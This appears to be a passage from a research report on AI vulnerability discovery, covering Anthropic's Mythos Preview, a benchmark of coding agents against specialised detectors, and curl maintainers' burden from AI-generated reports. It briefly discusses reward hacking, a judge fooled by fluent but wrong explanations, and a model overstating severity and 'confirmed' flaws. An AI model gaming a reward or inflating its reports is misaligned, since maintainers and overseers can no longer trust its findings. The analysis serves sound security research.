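One of these findings was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Its network code checked the end of a range of data but not the start. This omission is normally harmless, but an extreme start value makes a later comparison overflow, and the system then writes through a null pointer and crashes. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

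Carlini and colleagues write that they did not explicitly train the model for these abilities, and attribute them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, a developer can get a strong vulnerability finder without designing a reward for one. But some general models, such as Xiaomi's, have had security training.

### What outside reviewers confirmed

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of what its models have found in open-source software. The table gives the totals for 2 November 2026.

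| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates, before any human review | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. The rate could be lower for the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic prioritises findings that look serious. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed findings include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix.

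The model's severity ratings have been less reliable. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. The following month, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covered 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

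Only 12% of the reported findings have a known patch, partly because many of the reports are recent. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes and more than 1,600 duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger, and treats the duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws first. However, Anthropic's glossary defines these duplicates as repeats of its own findings, so they are better evidence that Anthropic recorded the same bug more than once.

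Results from software makers are more persuasive than counts of candidate vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that Mozilla's tests of Mythos Preview led to 271 security fixes in Firefox 150. Earlier tests of Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6 found less than a tenth as many flaws.

### Is Mythos Preview unusual?

Other companies' models also find real flaws. In April 2026, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for limited release. OpenAI's security tool, Codex Security, was already in use on curl, a widely used data transfer program, where it and two other AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Google's Big Sleep agent found its first previously unknown flaw in real software in late 2024. These results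 are too different to rank the companies.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the idea that Mythos is better at finding vulnerabilities than other models. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, also saw no evidence in Mythos's results on curl that it was a significant advance over earlier tools. But those tools had already found many of the easier bugs in curl.

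Carlini and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by running each model once from each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused 150 to 175 crashes in the lowest of five severity tiers and about 100 in the next. Mythos Preview caused a total of 595 across those two tiers. This is good evidence of progress over Anthropic's earlier models, but the test didn't include models from OpenAI or Google.

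### General agents against specialised pipelines

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 methods: four traditional analysers, two general coding agents (OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code) and five specialised methods. The specialised methods were fixed procedures built around a general model, and none was a small model trained to find vulnerabilities.

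The first test used 265 known vulnerabilities (110 in C/C++ and 155 in Java) from eight CWE categories. In the second, the methods scanned 24 current open-source projects or parts of projects, checking each project or part for one category. Codex ran on GPT-5.4 and Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the specialised methods' results with GPT-5.4 and includes CodeQL as an example of a traditional analyser. Some totals are smaller because some methods don't support every category.

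| Method | Known C/C++ flaws found | Known Java flaws found | False warnings, C/C++ projects | False warnings, Java projects | Average model cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 66 of 110 | 99 of 155 | 9% | 32% | $5.38 |
| Claude Code | 65 of 110 | 127 of 155 | 74% | 82% | $9.67 |
| RepoAudit | 2 of 110 | – | 95% | – | $85.15 |
| KNighter | 0 of 110 | – | 96% | – | $2.36 |
| IRIS | – | 33 of 105 | – | 79% | $2.02 |
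| INFERROI | – | 33 of 50 | – | 96% | $12.99 |
| LLMDFA | – | 1 of 39 | – | 100% | $58.29 |
| CodeQL | 15 of 110 | 22 of 155 | 86% | 77% | – |

The general agents found the most flaws overall. Codex and RepoAudit used the same model, but Codex found 66 of the C/C++ flaws and RepoAudit found 2, so the freedom to explore a project seems to matter a great deal. Some of these known flaws may have been in the models' training data, but that can't explain the gap between two methods that use the same model.

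The agents' main weakness was failing to recognise project-specific functions. In one known flaw, a Linux function leaks memory by returning early without releasing it. Neither agent noticed that `nlmsg_new` allocates that memory, probably because the file has more than 17,000 lines. Small detectors face a similar problem with `devm_kasprintf()` when the prompt leaves out its helpers.

Li and colleagues then gave four of the methods a list of the functions each project uses to allocate and release memory. With the list, Codex found 45 of 50 known memory leaks, up from 34; Claude Code found 48, up from 40; CodeQL found 28, up from 3; and RepoAudit found 24, up from none. Correct information about a project can therefore help both an agent and an ordinary analyser.

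### Why the warnings were wrong

The researchers sampled 6,442 warnings from the 24 projects, including results from the specialised methods' original models. They classified 5,896 of these warnings as false and assigned each a main cause:

- In 63%, the method mistook harmless code for a risky operation or misread what a function does.
- In 15%, it failed to follow the code across functions, files or modules.
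- In 9%, it overlooked something that made the code safe, such as a check or a later release of memory.

These shares depend heavily on IRIS with its original model, GPT-4, which produced almost a third of the false warnings.

CodeQL reported 6,345 possible null pointer dereferences in the multimedia project gpac. Most came from a simple rule that flags calls whose results the code never checks, as in `make_buffer`. These were false alarms, because gpac's conventions guarantee that those functions don't return NULL. Claude Code made a different mistake when it reported a memory leak in a Linux function whose caller releases the memory.

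Across the 24 projects, Codex produced 44 warnings, and 35 of them were classified as real. Claude Code produced 131, but only 28 were classified as real. The total model cost per real finding was about $3.70 for Codex and $8.30 for Claude Code. This doesn't include the cost of checking warnings, which would widen the gap.

Li and colleagues suggest that Codex was more accurate because it made more tool calls per warning, 32 compared with Claude Code's 21. But an agent can also have a higher ratio because it reports fewer warnings. Claude Code made almost twice as many calls in total, so effort alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

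Codex also classified all the warnings, including its own. The researchers checked 621 of its decisions by hand and found 94% correct. They sampled up to five "real" and five "false" warnings for each method and project, which should have covered all 44 of Codex's own warnings. Self-grading is therefore less of a concern, although the paper doesn't report accuracy separately for those 44.

### What reports cost maintainers

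Somebody has to check each report, whether or not the flaw is real. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI slop" for security reports and patches that read well but are technically wrong. These include invented vulnerabilities, patches that don't fix the cause, and old findings rewritten as new ones. Reviewers used to treat clear writing as a sign of careful work, but now they may have to trace the code to reject a well-written report.

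The survey's main example is curl. By mid-2025, about 20% of submissions to its bug bounty were AI slop, and only about 5% were valid. In January 2026, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced the end of the bounty to remove the incentive for weak reports.

Ding and colleagues also criticise evaluations that reward correct form and working output but miss faulty logic in convincing artefacts. VULPO's judge could have a similar weakness if it accepted a fluent but wrong explanation. However, the survey criticises only evaluations, and it gives no evidence that a training reward produced the reports sent to curl.

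The quality of reports then improved, but the workload grew. According to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), curl was receiving more than one security report a day by May, twice the rate of 2025. The team has to verify each report and judge its importance. For a confirmed vulnerability, it also has to write a patch and a public advisory, and work out when the bug first appeared. Stenberg was working more than ever and worried about the rest of the team.

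That month, curl also received its first report from Mythos Preview, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described behaviour that curl already documents.

In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that maintainers can sign up for, sent curl another 45 reports. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's decisions:

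| Decision | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only five (11%) identified a vulnerability. As with `make_buffer`, an outsider can't always exploit a real bug. The curl team had also recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

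These 45 reports show how most of a model's findings can be real while few are vulnerabilities. They don't directly test the 94.2% confirmation rate, because that rate covers only findings that outside firms reviewed.

Anthropic is now leaving more of this checking to maintainers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for them. The November dashboard shows only 3,225, after Anthropic removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings. In May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

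### Where small detectors still have an advantage

A small detector can run on ordinary hardware. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model take about 8 gigabytes, which often fits on a single graphics card. Small detectors can also compete with general models on narrow tasks. VULPO-4B roughly ties with DeepSeek-V3.1 on P-Pass@1, and the largest Antares model nearly matches GPT-5.5 at naming vulnerable files.

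The savings from a small detector depend on how people use it. In Li and colleagues' study, Codex read about 2 million tokens per project. At OpenVul's average of 2,242 tokens per input, that many tokens would cover only about 870 functions, far fewer than a large project contains. A small model is cheaper per token, but a general agent can save tokens by choosing what to read. Small detectors are therefore better suited to checking the few functions a commit changes than to scanning a whole project.

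False alarms could also cancel out the savings, and *VULPO*'s results don't show how many warnings a developer would have to check.

Privacy is a clearer advantage, because a local detector keeps code on the owner's machines. Codex and Claude Code ran through their companies' online services, so any code they read left the researchers' server. DREA offers only partial privacy, because its paid model still receives summaries of the code.

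Local models also don't depend on a company's permission. Stenberg signed a contract for access to Mythos Preview and waited weeks, but had to accept a scan run by someone else. OSS Scanner is easier to join, but Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic officially says which model it uses. That makes it hard to tell whether a change in the results comes from the code or the model.

Open models are especially useful for research on reward hacking. Anyone with enough computing power can retrain OpenVul under a different reward and compare the new model's answers with the original's. Outsiders can't do that with Mythos Preview, so they can't test how its training produced its abilities.
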